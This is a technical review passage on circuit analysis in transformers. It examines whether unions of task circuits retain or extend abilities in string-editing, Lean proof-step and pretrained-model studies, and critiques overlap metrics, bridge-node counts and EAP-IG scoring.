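The losses on task *A* are better evidence of interference, since the filler stays the same. The shift circuit scores 95%, but adding the echo circuit's neurons reduces this to 56%, although the full model, which contains all of these neurons, scores 99%. One likely reason is that the restored neurons read from a residual stream that still contains a lot of filler, so their outputs differ from those in the full model. The shift mask was never trained with those outputs present.

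### The filler also changes the circuits

The choice of filler affects which neurons the search selects, and so which circuits go into a union. Mondorf and colleagues extracted a second set of circuits using zero ablation. For six of the ten operations, the mean-ablation and zero-ablation circuits had an IoU of only 0.19 to 0.24. The mean-ablation circuits for reverse and swap, which are different operations, had an IoU of 0.42. Two circuits for the same task can therefore overlap less than circuits for two different tasks, which is one sign that a task does not have a unique circuit.

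The difference in size between the mean-ablation and zero-ablation circuits does not explain their low overlap. The circuit for reverse keeps 16% of activations with mean ablation and 11% with zero ablation, so the IoU would be about 0.69 if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger, but the measured IoU is 0.21.

Zero ablation would remove the problem of order, but it produced worse circuits for most of the operations. Its repeat circuit got 23% of repeat prompts right, compared with 86% for mean ablation, and its swap circuit got 25% of swap prompts right, compared with 94%. The two methods gave closer results on the two-string operations. All five published unions use mean ablation.

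### Where the new abilities come from

The researchers suggest that the gains may occur because adding the neurons of circuit *B* shifts the activations of circuit *A* towards those of *B*, and the result happens to resemble the activations that the full model uses for a third task. Repeat ∪ reverse would then echo because its activations have moved close to those that lead the rest of the model to echo. This shift could also explain why the union gets worse at repeating.

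They did not test this explanation. One could test it by recording the union's activations on echo prompts and checking whether they are closer to the full model's activations than the repeat circuit's are. Even if the explanation is right, one couldn't use it to predict which third task the activations will resemble. Nothing about repeating and reversing suggests echoing, which requires neither a second copy of the string nor a change of order.

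The repeat circuit and the union of repeat and reverse use the same filler, so the rise from 6% to 78% on echo must come from the neurons that only the reverse circuit contains. Some of these neurons may have nothing to do with reversing and instead help the model recognise the word "echo" or decide when to stop writing. That explanation is more mundane than a new skill emerging from two old ones, but neither has been tested.

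The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Echoing a string means copying it and adding one more symbol, and the repeat circuit already gets 90% of copy prompts right. Its faithfulness on echo prompts is 0.83 on average, and 0.64 at the positions where repeating and echoing require different symbols. An answer with even one wrong symbol counts as wrong, so a small correction at the end of the string could raise accuracy from near zero to a high score.

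Overlap does not predict the gain either. According to the reported IoM values, the repeat circuit contains 50% of the echo circuit, the swap circuit 49% and the reverse circuit 46%. Yet repeat ∪ reverse scores 78% on echo and swap ∪ repeat scores 13%, although these overlaps would suggest similar scores. The comparison isn't clean, since the first union uses the averages for repeat and the second those for swap. Pairwise overlaps also don't determine how much of the echo circuit each union contains. The share of the target circuit inside the union would be a more sensible predictor, and anyone with the masks could compute it, but the paper does not report it.

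### How much this says about composition

Retention has the weakest support of the three claims. The best result for a source task is 84%, from swap ∪ repeat on swap, compared with 94% for the swap circuit alone, and several scores collapse. An auditor who merged two of these circuits could not assume that the union would still perform both source tasks.

There is evidence for extension, at least in the sense of doing a further task that neither circuit could do well. The unions are also much smaller than the full model. Repeat keeps 20% of the activations and reverse 16%, so their union keeps at most 36%, and less given their overlap. None of the other unions exceeds 36%. However, the paper does not compare the unions with random sets of neurons of the same size, a comparison Sheng and Fu later made for proof steps, so it is unclear whether the echo gain depends specifically on the reverse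 circuit.

Echo, shift and the other further tasks are atomic operations from the same list of ten, so they are not composite tasks either. A composite task for the repeat and reverse circuits would be "repeat reverse A B C", which should give C B A C B A. Mondorf and colleagues did not run any union on nested commands like this, although their base model had trained on them and scored 87.8% on the official test set, which includes them. Their experiment shows that merging two circuits can produce a third ability, but it does not show that merging the circuits for two operations lets the network apply one after the other.

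The evidence on intersections is even more limited. The researchers define the intersection of two masks and use it to measure overlap, but they never run one as a circuit. They therefore don't answer their own question of whether echo, repeat and swap use the model's copying mechanism. One test would be to run only the neurons shared by the copy and echo circuits on copy prompts. Another would be to remove the copy circuit from the echo circuit and see whether it can still echo. The overlap figures show only that the circuits have neurons in common, and those neurons might do something as general as reading symbols from the prompt.

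The paper doesn't propose a rule for predicting which abilities a union will gain, and the five published unions are too few to derive one. They cover five of the fifteen possible pairs of one-string circuits, each in only one order, and include no two-string circuits. The researchers caution that their results come from one small model trained on one artificial dataset and may not carry over to larger models or more varied tasks.

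Some evidence suggests that modularity can predict how well a whole model handles new combinations. *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* (2026) measures how consistently a network's internal activations respond when one part of a compositional input changes. Across four transformer designs and two datasets, one of them SCAN, this measure correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on unfamiliar combinations. Such a score could help someone choose between models, but it would not show that the repeat and reverse circuits together can perform echo, or whether they can handle "repeat reverse A B C".

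## Unions of proof-step circuits and the components they miss

Sheng and Fu tested unions of atomic circuits on composite tasks, which the string-editing study did not do. Their tasks are single steps in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

### The benchmark

Each prompt lists some known facts and a goal, and the model has to write the next tactic, which is a command that advances the proof. Take the goal (p ∧ q) ∨ r, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The prompt supplies proofs of p, q and an irrelevant proposition d, under the names `h_p`, `h_q` and `h_d`. It supplies no proof of r, so the model has to prove the left side of the "or". The correct tactic is

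`exact Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)`

Here `And.intro` joins the two proofs into a proof of p ∧ q, and `Or.inl` uses the result to prove the whole goal. Names and irrelevant facts change from prompt to prompt, which makes answers harder to memorise.

There are four atomic tasks. AND has the goal p ∧ q. OR-L and OR-R both have the goal p ∨ q, but OR-L supplies a proof of the left side and OR-R a proof of the right. In ID, the goal is already among the known facts, so the model only has to name it. The five composite tasks nest these steps:

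| Composite task | Goal | Atomic circuits in the matched union |
|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | (p ∧ q) ∨ r | AND, OR-L |
| OR-AND | (p ∨ q) ∧ r | AND, OR-L |
| AND-OR-AND | (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ s) | AND, OR-L |
| NESTED-AND | (p ∧ q) ∧ r | AND, ID |
| NESTED-OR | (p ∨ q) ∨ r | OR-L, ID |

Three of the five tasks have the same matched union, because a union depends on which steps a task needs but not on how they nest.

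### Training the models

The models are eight-layer transformers with 415.7 million parameters. Sheng and Fu trained dense versions, which can use all their weights, and weight-sparse versions, in which training holds 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights at zero. Sparse models are easier to break down into circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that their circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar training loss.

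Training has a supervised stage and then a reinforcement learning stage. In the standard version, called Curriculum, supervised training uses only atomic proofs for the first 30%, then gradually adds composite proofs, and covers all nine tasks in the last 40%. Two variants, Atomic-only and Composition-only, restrict supervised training to one kind of proof. The reinforcement learning stage uses only composite proofs in all three versions.

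The researchers also varied the prompts. The narrow dataset uses one basic format. The moderately expanded dataset adds longer names, more irrelevant facts and prompts that state the goal first, and the extensively expanded dataset adds further formats. The results below come from different datasets, which limits how far one can combine them.

### Three kinds of circuit

Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit from their models. The core circuit is a mask over feed-forward neurons and the output channels of the attention heads. The model's dimensions imply 81,920 such nodes. The search keeps the mask with which the model gets the most tactics exactly right when everything outside the mask is ablated.

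The extended support graph uses a similar search over a longer list of nodes, adding the components that read from the residual stream, determine where each head attends, and write results back. The fixed-loss pruning graph starts from a ranking of components and keeps the fewest top-ranked ones that hold the prediction error within a set limit.

The core circuits are large. In the two expanded datasets, the average core circuit for a composite task keeps between 51% and 78% of the nodes, depending on how the model was trained. The pruning graphs use a different list of nodes and keep about 25% of it at the main error budget, although 29% of the graphs fail to meet that budget.

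### Keeping only the atomic circuits

To test the unions, Sheng and Fu kept the matched union for each composite task, ablated all other nodes, and measured the share of target predictions that the model still made. They did the same with a mismatched union and with random sets of nodes. The results are averages over the five composite tasks and three random seeds, for models trained on the narrow dataset.

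| Circuit and model | Matched union | Mismatched union | Random nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, dense | 92.6% | 77.4% | 29.8% |
| Core, 75% sparse | 92.0% | 72.2% | 33.2% |
| Extended support, dense | 85.9% | 71.9% | 11.0% |
| Extended support, 75% sparse | 88.4% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
| Fixed-loss pruning, dense | 93.7% | 89.3% | 13.3% |
| Fixed-loss pruning, 75% sparse | 95.6% | 83.0% | 9.2% |

The matched union does better in every row, so the choice of atomic circuits matters. For core circuits, its lead over the mismatched union is 15 points in the dense model and 20 in the sparse one. Part of this lead could come from size, because a mismatched union must have low overlap with the right circuits but need not have the same number of nodes. On the other hand, a very different control isn't possible with only four atomic tasks. The only pair that avoids both AND and OR-L is OR-R with ID, and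 OR-R also involves proving an "or".

The mismatched union's lead over random nodes is much larger, at 48 and 39 points for core circuits. Sheng and Fu suggest that the tasks share cues about format. For instance, every answer in their examples begins with `exact`, and every task requires the model to find the goal and copy the name of a proof. The mismatched core circuits provide about three quarters of the matched union's advantage over random nodes in the dense model, and 95% of it for the pruning graph.

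There is similar evidence of sharing in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether removing a circuit harms its own task more than other tasks. For circuits from one widely used extraction method, the average difference was only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

The core circuits are also so large that their unions may be close to the full model, which makes a high score less impressive. If two random masks each keep 70% of a network, their union keeps 91% of it. This objection applies less to the pruning graphs, which are smaller, but in the dense model they also show the smallest benefit from choosing the right circuits.

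These averages don't show that the union predicts the full model's behaviour either, because a mean over five tasks cannot show whether the union does badly on the same composite tasks as the full model.

### Counting the bridge nodes

The bridge fraction is the share of a composite task's circuit *C* that consists of bridge nodes, which lie outside the circuits *A*₁ and *A*₂ for its atomic tasks:

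bridge fraction = |*C* ∖ (*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂)| / |*C*|

Sheng and Fu measured it in models trained on the two expanded datasets, after reinforcement learning, and compared it with the gain in composite accuracy from reinforcement learning. Each row below averages over five sparsity levels and three seeds. The last column, explained after the table, is not from their paper.

| Dataset and supervised training | Composite accuracy after RL | Gain from RL (points) | Core circuit size | Bridge fraction | Expected by chance |
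|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, Curriculum | 68.5% | 24.6 | 51% | 0.343 | 0.24 |
| Moderate, Atomic-only | 4.3% | at most 4.3 | 77% | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| Moderate, Composition-only | 50.6% | 14.2 | 72% | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| Extensive, Curriculum | 78.0% | 31.3 | 67% | 0.161 | 0.11 |
| Extensive, Atomic-only | 5.6% | at most 5.6 | 78% | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| Extensive, Composition-only | 57.8% | 18.1 | 71% | 0.028 | 0.08 |

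The two Curriculum conditions have both the largest gains and the largest bridge fractions. Sheng and Fu treat this as only a directional pattern because it rests on two conditions. It doesn't establish that reinforcement learning taught these models to combine atomic steps by adding components. Between the two Curriculum models, the one with the larger bridge fraction gained less, and the Composition-only models gained 14 and 18 points with almost no bridge nodes.

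Circuit size could explain much of the pattern. Suppose the composite circuit and both atomic circuits are random masks, each keeping a share *f* of the nodes. A node in the composite circuit is then missing from a given atomic circuit with probability 1 − *f*, and from both with probability (1 − *f*)². Smaller circuits therefore produce larger bridge fractions even if nothing about them is specific to composition.

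The last column of the table shows this formula's predictions with *f* set to the size of the composite circuit. The two conditions with the highest observed values also have the highest predicted values, and their observed values are about 1.5 times the predicted ones. The Curriculum models may have a real excess of bridge nodes, but it is much smaller than the contrast between 0.343 and 0.054 suggests. The calculation assumes that atomic and composite circuits are the same size, and a proper comparison would use the actual size of each atomic circuit.

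### Removing the bridge nodes

Deleting the bridge nodes tests more directly whether a model needs them. Sheng and Fu removed them by mean ablation and tested the rest of the model on 200 examples of each task. They counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly when given the correct tokens before it. This is easier than writing the whole answer unaided, because an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

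The clearest results come from the 75%-sparse model after reinforcement learning on the narrow dataset. Its accuracy on composite tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while its accuracy on atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or more.

The researchers also ran a control with equal numbers of bridge and non-bridge nodes, matched by layer, node type and the score each node received in the mask search. There were often too few suitable non-bridge nodes to match the whole bridge set, so they used smaller subsets, drawn three times.

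| Composite task | Intact model | All bridge nodes removed | Subset of bridge nodes removed | Matched non-bridge nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | 100% | 93% | 96.5–97% | 1–8.5% |
| OR-AND | 99.5% | 94% | 94–94.5% | 0–1% |
| AND-OR-AND | 99% | 46% | 79–85.5% | 0% |
| NESTED-AND | 99.5% | 40.5% | 80.5–86% | 0% |
| NESTED-OR | 97.5% | 29.5% | 84–92% | 0% |

The high atomic accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Bridge nodes lie outside the atomic circuits by definition, so removing them leaves those circuits intact and should preserve accuracy on the atomic tasks. The fall in composite accuracy is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition.

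The last column shows that the model depends far more on other nodes. The matched subsets contain only 4% to 7% of all nodes, but removing the non-bridge subsets ruined performance on the composite tasks and most of the atomic performance. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) warns that a large effect from removing a circuit can reflect damage to general-purpose components, and that seems to have happened here. Such damage would also explain why the random sets did so badly in the union test. A random set is likely to miss some of these essential nodes, which makes it easy to beat.

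Sheng and Fu compared the two kinds of node using a selectivity score, the drop in composite accuracy minus the average drop on the two atomic tasks. In the 75%-sparse model, the bridge subset was 12 to 17 points more selective than the non-bridge subset on AND-OR-AND, NESTED-AND and NESTED-OR. It was 11 points less selective on OR-AND, and there was no clear difference on AND-OR.

This score can mislead when a model is already bad at the composite task. The dense model gets only 30% of NESTED-OR proofs right, and removing all its bridge nodes leaves that figure unchanged. Yet its bridge subset comes out 70 points more selective. The same 70 points would result if removing the non-bridge subset reduced accuracy to zero on every task, a drop of 30 points on the composite task and 100 on the atomic ones. The bridge nodes would then look selective only because removing the other nodes does so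 much damage.

The effect of removing bridge nodes also varies from model to model. Across four models and five tasks, composite accuracy fell by more than five points in 11 of the 20 cases and by at most one point in the other nine. In the dense model after reinforcement learning, AND-OR has 53,950 bridge nodes, about two thirds of all nodes, and removing them left accuracy unchanged at 53.5%. The search evidently kept many nodes that the model does not need for this task, so a node's presence in the bridge set is poor evidence that it helps with composition.

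### How the union can be enough when the model needs the bridge nodes

In the 75%-sparse model, these results seem to conflict because removing more nodes did less damage. Keeping only the matched union removes all the bridge nodes and everything else outside the union, yet 92% of predictions survive. Removing only the bridge nodes leaves an average composite accuracy of about 61%.

The union test measures whether the atomic circuits are sufficient, and the removal test measures whether the bridge nodes are necessary. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a circuit as sufficient if it retains the behaviour on its own, and necessary if removing it from the model removes the behaviour. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has backups for it.

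Backup components cannot fully explain the conflict, though. If the bridge nodes were only a second route to the answer, the atomic circuits would still provide the first route after the bridge nodes were removed. Interference from nodes outside both sets may be a better explanation. In NESTED-OR, some of these outside nodes might push the model towards `Or.inl h_p`, the right answer for p ∨ q alone, while the bridge nodes counteract that push. Keeping only the union would then remove both effects, while removing only the bridge nodes would leave the push unopposed. Sheng and Fu did not test this idea.

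The conflict could also come from differences in how the two tests were run. Both use the narrow dataset, but the union scores average over three seeds and the removal test uses one. The scoring may also differ. If the union test gives credit for individual tokens, a union could keep 92% of them and still get far fewer whole answers right. Running the matched union in the same model, on the same 200 examples and with the same scoring, would show how much of the conflict is real.

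The bridge fractions of 0.343 and 0.161 come from models trained on the expanded datasets. The removal tests on models trained with reinforcement learning used the narrow dataset, so they don't show whether the models with the largest bridge fractions depend on their bridge nodes. Sheng and Fu also removed bridge nodes from two models trained on the moderately expanded dataset, but these had received only supervised training. In the sparse model, removal cut performance on NESTED-AND from 99.5% to zero and barely affected the other four composite tasks.

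### An overlap that came from breaking ties

Sheng and Fu also report a result that casts doubt on measuring overlap at all. They compared a dense model with a 75%-sparse one by computing the IoU of the ten most important attention heads in each circuit. On prompts that both models solved, the IoU was 0.666. Each model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would have an IoU of about 0.005, and 0.666 looks like strong evidence that the models use the same heads.

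But the researchers had ranked heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through them, and many heads tied. Their program broke ties by head number, which favoured the same heads in both models. When they broke ties at random, the IoU fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same. A separate method, which scores individual weights and produced no ties at the cutoff, gave an IoU of 0.006, about what would be expected by chance.

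Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an IoU of 0.163. A random baseline that favours high-scoring groups gave 0.155, so this is no evidence of a shared mechanism either. Repeated extractions from one model had an IoU of 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77, so even this overlap has to be compared with a baseline.

This uncertainty also affects bridge nodes, because identifying them depends on the exact membership of three circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it "strong non-uniqueness" when a model has two faithful circuits for one task with little overlap between them. If AND has two such circuits, the same node can be a bridge node when the union includes one of them and an ordinary atomic node when it includes the other. Even in small networks trained on Boolean functions, an exhaustive search cited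 in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits that made no errors.

Sheng and Fu ask researchers to state which kind of circuit they report, how they extracted and pruned it, and how they scored components and broke ties. A study should also give its random baseline, the level at which it compares circuits, and any control tests. It should state whether the graph treats a head's queries and keys, which together determine where the head attends, as one node or two. That choice made little difference to circuit size in Sheng and Fu's models, but circuits of similar size can contain different components.

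### Atomic skill without composite skill

A model's accuracy on atomic proofs can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on composite ones. After reinforcement learning, the Atomic-only models got about 62% of atomic proofs right on the moderately expanded dataset and 57% on the extensively expanded one, judging by their overall and composite averages. They got only 4% and 6% of composite proofs right, even though reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, used only composite proofs.

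By contrast, the Composition-only models solved 51% and 58% of composite proofs but, by the same calculation, only about 4% and 3% of atomic ones. Someone who tested only their atomic skills would expect them to fail at composite proofs. Their low bridge fractions are also hard to interpret, because the atomic circuits in the union come from models that mostly cannot do the atomic tasks.

High accuracy on atomic tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on composite ones. In the dense model from the removal test, atomic accuracy stayed at 97.5% or more after the bridge nodes were removed, so the model had the atomic skills. Its composite accuracy ranged from 30% on NESTED-OR to 99.5% on NESTED-AND. It also scored 99% on OR-AND and 53.5% on AND-OR, which have the same matched union. No measure based only on which nodes that union contains, such as its size, could predict both scores. Predicting them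 would require running the union on each task, and Sheng and Fu report those results only as averages.

The Curriculum models practised all five composite tasks but did not learn a general method for nesting proof steps. On the narrow dataset, they averaged 95.8% on familiar kinds of prompt after reinforcement learning but 0.42% on more deeply nested proofs. Changes in format lowered accuracy almost as much, to 2.9% when the prompt stated the goal first and 0.5% when the irrelevant facts changed in an unfamiliar way. The Atomic-only models averaged only 42.9% on familiar prompts but did better than the Curriculum models on the deeper proofs, at 9.0%. The 92% retention of the matched unions therefore applies to five practised patterns, and Sheng and Fu did not test whether the unions would have predicted the failure on deeper proofs.

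## What circuits for related tasks share in pretrained language models

The string-editing and Lean experiments used transformers that the researchers had trained on a short list of tasks. A pretrained language model learns from ordinary text, so nobody decides which tasks it learns together. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits in Pythia-1.4B, a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. The composite task was two-step arithmetic, such as (61 − 45) × 45. Its first subtask is to add or subtract, and its second is to multiply or divide the result.

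Before fine-tuning, the model solves 47% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 100, and 40% of multiplication and division problems. It solves only 0.9% of the two-step problems, far below the 19% or so that multiplying these two rates gives. That estimate is rough because the three sets of problems may not use the same range of numbers, but accuracy on the separate steps is again a poor predictor of accuracy on the two steps combined.

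### Scoring edges with integrated gradients

Wang, Hu and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find their circuits. EAP-IG is a fast substitute for activation patching, which measures an edge's importance directly. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt but replaces what one edge carries with what it carries on a corrupted prompt, a near-copy with a different right answer. If the output changes a lot, the edge matters. Activation patching takes a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491.

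Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once from the slope of the loss, *L*, which is a number that rises as the model does worse. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*,

EAP score = (*z′ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · ∇ᵥ*L*(clean prompt)

Here *zᵤ* and *z′ᵤ* are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*, taken at the clean prompt. The score is the change in *u*'s output multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that change. The estimate is good only if the gradient stays about the same between the clean and corrupted prompts.

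*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG to handle cases where the slope of the loss changes between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss falls from 1 to 0 as the activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Patching the edge with the corrupted activation would raise the loss by 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the slope at 2 is zero.

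EAP-IG averages the slope over *m* points on the straight line between the two prompts:

EAP-IG score = (*z′ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*L*(*z′* + (*k*/*m*)(*z* − *z′*)), for *k* = 1 to *m*

Without a subscript, *z* and *z′* are the embeddings of the two prompts, the lists of numbers that the model receives as input. Both Hanna and colleagues and Wang, Hu and colleagues use *m* = 5. If the activation in the example moves evenly along the line, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average slope is −0.4. The score is then (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1.

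This change can make a large difference. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this failure by giving a high score to one essential edge, from the input to the first feed-forward block. But EAP-IG is still an approximation. On the name task, Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with one choice of loss, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

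### How closely the union resembles the composite circuit

Wang, Hu and colleagues took the union of the circuits for the two arithmetic subtasks and compared its highest-scoring edges with those of the circuit for two-step problems. The table gives the number of shared edges.

| Circuits compared | Top 100 edges | Top 500 edges | Top 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and composite task | 69 | 259 | 470 |
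| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The overlap in the top row is far above chance. The model's dimensions imply more than 200,000 edges, so two random lists of 1,000 would share fewer than five. But more than half of the composite circuit's top 1,000 edges are missing from the union's top 1,000, so the paper's conclusion that the union "can effectively represent" the composite circuit is too strong.

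The lower two rows are also a weak baseline, because neither involves the composite circuit. A better baseline would compare the composite circuit with each subtask's circuit alone. If the multiplication/division circuit already shared 69 of the top 100 edges with the composite circuit, adding the other subtask's circuit would not have increased the overlap.

The corrupted prompts make this a real possibility. For the composite task, the researchers changed only the last number, so that (43 − 7) × 21 became (43 − 7) × 88. Pythia processes text from left to right, so its activations on "(43 − 7" are the same for both prompts. The difference *z′ᵤ* − *zᵤ* is zero there, and an edge's effect at those positions adds nothing to its score, however much the model depends on it. The circuit for two-step problems may therefore leave out much of the first step.

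The researchers also used the union to guide fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. An adapter's rank is the width of its two thin matrices, and it limits how much the adapter can change a layer. The researchers gave a rank of 32 to the five layers where the circuit's edges had changed most during an earlier round of fine-tuning, and a rank of 8 to the rest.

| How the higher rank was assigned | Trainable share of parameters | Accuracy on two-step problems |
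|---|---|---|
| Five layers from the composite circuit | 0.72% | 67.2% |
| Five layers from the union | 0.72% | 65.5% |
| Five random layers | 0.72% | 62.3% |
| Rank 32 in every layer | 1.75% | 64.7% |
| Rank 8 in every layer | 0.44% | 60.5% |

The union provides about two thirds of the composite circuit's advantage over random layers, and using it doesn't require extracting the composite circuit. This is useful, but choosing five layers out of 24 requires much less information than predicting behaviour. Layers that matter for two-step problems may also matter for arithmetic in general, and the paper doesn't test layers chosen from a single subtask's circuit.

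Wang, Hu and colleagues do not report running the union alone on two-step problems, the kind of test that Sheng and Fu ran on proof steps. Their results therefore show that the union resembles the composite circuit, but don't establish that the two behave alike.

### Mixing two tasks is different from combining them

A circuit can also be extracted from a dataset that contains two tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports circuits from datasets that mix prompts from two tasks, including even splits. Across the models, task pairs and mixing proportions tested, 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the circuits extracted for each task separately.

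This supports unions less than it seems to, because no prompt in a mixture needs both skills. A circuit for a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box needs only enough edges to answer each kind of prompt. A composite task that combines the two also needs a connection that passes the sum to the part that looks up boxes, and a union may lack it.

The extraction method also makes the high percentage almost inevitable. It averages each edge's score over all the prompts, so an edge's score on an even mixture is roughly the mean of its scores on the two tasks. This mean can't exceed both scores, so an edge near the top of the mixture's ranking must score well on at least one task and will usually be in that task's circuit. The method scores a composite circuit's edges on different prompts, so they need not be in the atomic circuits.

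Mixtures are more informative about retention, the claim that one circuit can still perform both source tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results for addition and boxes were as follows:

| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition prompts | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box prompts | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of these circuits keeps 5% of the model's edges, so the mixed circuit cannot contain the whole union. It contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges but still matches that circuit's score. Either many of the addition circuit's edges were unnecessary or some of the box circuit's edges can replace them.

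The unions of string-editing circuits lost much more on their source tasks. This may be because a search over a mixture chooses edges for both tasks together, while a union joins two sets chosen separately. The filler may also matter, since here it comes from each prompt's own corrupted version and does not favour either task. Mixing doesn't always work, however. With plain EAP on the same two tasks, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

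The paper also includes a small test that is closer to composition. A sum of three numbers, such as 10 + 30 + 20, takes two additions in a row, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 97% of these sums right. A circuit for sums of two numbers was faithful only on those, while a circuit for sums of three was faithful on both. Because both steps are addition, their matched union is just the two-number circuit, which was not enough for sums of three. This fits the idea that a chain needs components that its separate steps do not, but three-number prompts also differ in format and length, which could explain the result.

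### A circuit for names that also handles colours

When two tasks use similar skills, their circuits might contain a common part that performs the same function in both. The intersection would then itself be a building block. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provided the best-known early evidence for this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Using GPT-2 medium, they compared the name task with a task about coloured objects. A prompt in the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask for the colour of the pencil.

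The researchers chose these tasks because both seem to require searching the prompt for a match and copying a word. They traced the most important attention heads for each task and found 32 in total, 25 of which (78%) were in both circuits. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of heads as large as these circuits would share about two.

Both circuits use heads that detect a repeated word and mover heads that copy the answer. The name circuit connects these two kinds of head through three inhibition heads, which turn attention away from the repeated name. The colour circuit instead has three heads that gather information about the object in question and point the mover heads towards its colour. The name circuit also has a negative mover head, which makes the model less likely to produce the word that head attends to.

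GPT-2 medium always answers the colour question with one of the three colours listed, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active on this task but don't help, because they attend to all of the colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

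This intervention cannot improve the model in practice, because the experimenter has to know the right answer to identify the wrong colours. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, since a head that suppresses whatever it attends to will help when the experimenter directs it at the wrong answers. Adjusting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is better evidence of a shared function. These heads work mainly by redirecting the mover heads, which responded as expected from the name circuit. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The researchers used a circuit from one task to predict the effect of an intervention on another. They did not predict performance on a task that combines the two, but the result is much stronger evidence of reuse than a count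 of shared heads.

### Why overlap does not determine behaviour

Hanna and colleagues soon showed that such counts can be misleading. They extracted circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each circuit on the other tasks. Two circuits' overlap at first appeared to predict their faithfulness on each other's tasks well, with a correlation of 0.86 for overlap in components and 0.83 for overlap in edges.

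Much of that correlation comes from easy cases, where two circuits share almost nothing and fail on each other's tasks, or are nearly identical and succeed. Between these extremes, overlap is a much less useful predictor. In one task, the model names the category of a word, such as "gems" for diamonds, and in another it names the country a capital city belongs to. The circuits for these tasks had an IoU of 0.58 over their components. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. IoU is symmetric, so it cannot predict both scores. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar IoU of 0.64 and were highly faithful on each other's tasks.

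The category circuit is much larger than the others, which may explain why it does better on other tasks. The result also depends on which edges two circuits share. An overlap score counts every edge equally, but a circuit without the edge from the input to the first feed-forward block may be useless. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting edges by their importance. This would help only if the edges are ranked correctly, and Sheng and Fu's tie-breaking error shows how easily a ranking can create a false overlap.

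Overlap is also a poor guide to whether circuits for different versions of the same task are interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* covers 136 pairs of versions, such as the name task with two people and with three. In 43 pairs, each circuit was about as faithful on the other version as that version's own circuit. In 86 pairs this was true of only one circuit, and in seven of neither. The median IoU over edges was 0.54 when both circuits worked on the other version, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did, so overlap could not distinguish the first two groups.

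This is a problem for unions as well, because a skill may take a different form inside a composite task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for finding the first of eight objects in a list scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. A union that included this circuit could fail on a composite task that required the eighth object, even though the circuit is nominally for the right skill.

### Removing what two circuits share

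The intersection of two circuits may contain components that only related tasks use, or components that the model needs for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this by removing circuits and measuring how much performance on other tasks drops. It covers five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions. For each task, it extracts a circuit from each of 1,000 prompts, keeping the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these 1,000 circuits.

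The researchers defined a specificity gap, which is the drop in a task's accuracy when they removed its own circuit minus the average drop when they removed another task's circuit. They tried circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and circuits made of single neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. They used a second scoring method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP with a signal that tracks how much each layer contributes to the output.

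| Components | Scoring method | Gap with zero ablation (points) | Gap with mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
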